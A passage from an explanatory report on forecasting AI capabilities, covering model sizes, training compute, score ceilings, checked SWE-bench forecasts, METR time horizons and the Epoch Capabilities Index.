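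Density also doesn't account for the compute used in training. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. The smallest model grew only from 7 to 8 billion parameters, but its ECI score rose by 18 points and its training took more than eight times the compute. Much of the rise in density may come from such increases in training compute. When Zhang and colleagues held training compute fixed instead of size, the best attainable scores on four of six tests barely changed from one period to the next. Mathematics scores did improve, but mainly for models trained with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement for those trained with the least.

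### How large are the leading models?

Leading models grew about 15,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, from 117 million parameters to roughly 1.8 trillion. They then shrank to around 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Erdil's December 2024 estimates.

The estimates come from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil combined these figures with a model of what it costs to run large networks, and warned that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

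Erdil gives several reasons for the decline. Demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, and when running a model costs more than training it, training a smaller model on more text saves money. Developers were also adopting Chinchilla's recommendation of fewer parameters and more tokens, which could reduce model size only once. Reasoning models write many tokens that users never see, so each token has to be cheap. Finally, generating training text with other models let developers use more compute without making the final model larger.

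Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish sizes. Among models with published sizes, the largest passed GPT-4 in size in 2026, with Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion. Closed models may be growing too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led its test of factual recall by seven points, and took this as a sign that the model could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

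Newer hardware makes large models more practical. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. If the operator stores each parameter in 4 bits and leaves half of the memory free for the text being processed, the server can hold about 640 billion parameters. A rack of Nvidia's later GB200 processors has about 14 terabytes and can hold roughly 14 trillion parameters under the same assumptions.

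How much further models will grow is very uncertain. If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, the rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens gives the number of active parameters:

N = √(C / 6r)

Suppose a developer in 2031 has 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, the best ratio is 240 training tokens per active parameter, and the model has 30 times as many total parameters as active ones. The model would have 12 trillion active parameters and 350 trillion in total, and would need 2,800 trillion training tokens. If only 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, the developer might split the shortfall between training on the text 3.7 times and making the model 3.7 times larger. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with the same limit on text in every row.

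| Training compute | Tokens per active parameter, before the limit on text | Total divided by active | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 240 | 30 | 44 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 120 | 8 | 53 trillion | 420 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |

These figures are illustrations rather than predictions, because they assume that developers can build and power the data centres, that they will keep training models in roughly the same way, and that customers will pay for the results. We could not infer even from a correct figure what such a model could do. By the published Chinchilla formula, the parameter penalty for a dense model with 44 trillion parameters is below 0.01 nats, and nobody knows which abilities a model would gain as that penalty shrinks further.

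### Forecasting from training compute

Training compute should predict capabilities better than size does, because it also depends on the amount of training text. Zhang and colleagues measured how well compute predicts the performance of finished models, using about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026. Most were versions that companies or hobbyists had trained further. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below and treated it as a realistic ceiling. This ceiling follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows.

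| Test | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH (mixed hard tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 54% | No, rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42% | Yes |

To check stability, the researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two points of the intended 98%. Most of these periods were only three months long, so this was not a very demanding check. But the curves also held up on 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, again with mathematics as the main exception.

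Accounting for compute reduced the average error in the share of models below the ceiling by less than one might expect, from 3.6 percentage points with one flat ceiling for all models to 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve.

A developer planning a model could use these ceilings to judge whether a target score is realistic for a given compute budget, but not to predict whether their own model will reach it. On mathematics and instruction-following, base models scored far below the ceiling, so the result depended heavily on later training, which the compute figure leaves out. A new training method could also raise the ceiling, as has already happened in mathematics.

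### Checking a forecast about software agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared compute with release date as a basis for forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. In backtests on 38 models, compute predicted an individual model's score better than release date did, with a typical error of 10 percentage points against 15. For the best model at a given time, the most accurate method used the date to extrapolate a general ability score, then converted that into a benchmark score, with a typical error of 8 points.

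For their actual forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used a similar method, with Arena ratings as the measure of general ability because these are public even for closed models. One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. Scores depend partly on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and reports the results of its actions, so they made separate forecasts for the best public scaffolds and for a simple one of their own.

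| Forecast from February 2025 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best scaffolds, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in early 2026 |
| Best scaffolds reach 90% | March 2026 | 93.9% by April 2026 |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | 97% by September 2026 |

Anthropic reported the 80.9% score for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, as listed in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not generally available at the time. The results for simple scaffolds come from Willison and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

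The forecast for the best scaffolds was six points too high for January but about right on when scores would pass 90%. That is a good result for a method that uses only the models' release dates and ratings. However, its 95% interval for the 90% mark ran from October 2025 to September 2027, so the accuracy of the timing was partly luck.

The forecast for the simple scaffold was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best scaffolds to beat it by 33 points, but they led by only about four because newer models no longer needed most of the outside help. The researchers had warned that their method didn't account for models that reason at length. Their scaffold also stopped after 50 messages and differed from those used for the later scores. Such differences can affect results. Scores on the same benchmark rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and raised its token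 limits in February 2026.

A benchmark is useful for this kind of forecast only until models solve nearly all of it. Vals AI has since archived SWE-bench Verified, where the best models' scores of 96% and 97% are now too close to tell them apart.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

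METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). If that pace continues, the horizon will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, a year later. It would reach about 98 hours with the slower doubling time of 196 days, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the whole period it covers.

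Forecasters have no firm basis for choosing between those rates. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training with rewards took up a sizable share of compute budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, since doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year.

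The measurements are also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find its limit, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly used up.

Most of the tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is growing.

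In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure, though the ratio is only approximate because the tasks and models differ. The success rate had been 23% in March, so agents were improving quickly on real work too. METR's trend is useful for forecasting software tasks with clear answers, but a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can take over half of an employee's three-day assignments.

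### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more kinds of tests than the time horizon, and its trend has already been checked against new models. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line gives a score of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2, released three days earlier, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. That score is at the top of the interval, and the line doesn't reach it until about five months later.

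A forecaster who had used the older trend would have done far worse. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The trend predicted well until developers changed how they trained and ran their models, and a forecaster could not have foreseen that change from the earlier scores.

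Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures. After the first reasoning models appeared, progress became two to three times as fast on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. It didn't speed up on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models with rewards. An overall score can't show whether writing, judgement or factual recall improved at the same rate.

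The latest acceleration doesn't seem to come from scale either. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to the use of AI in the research.
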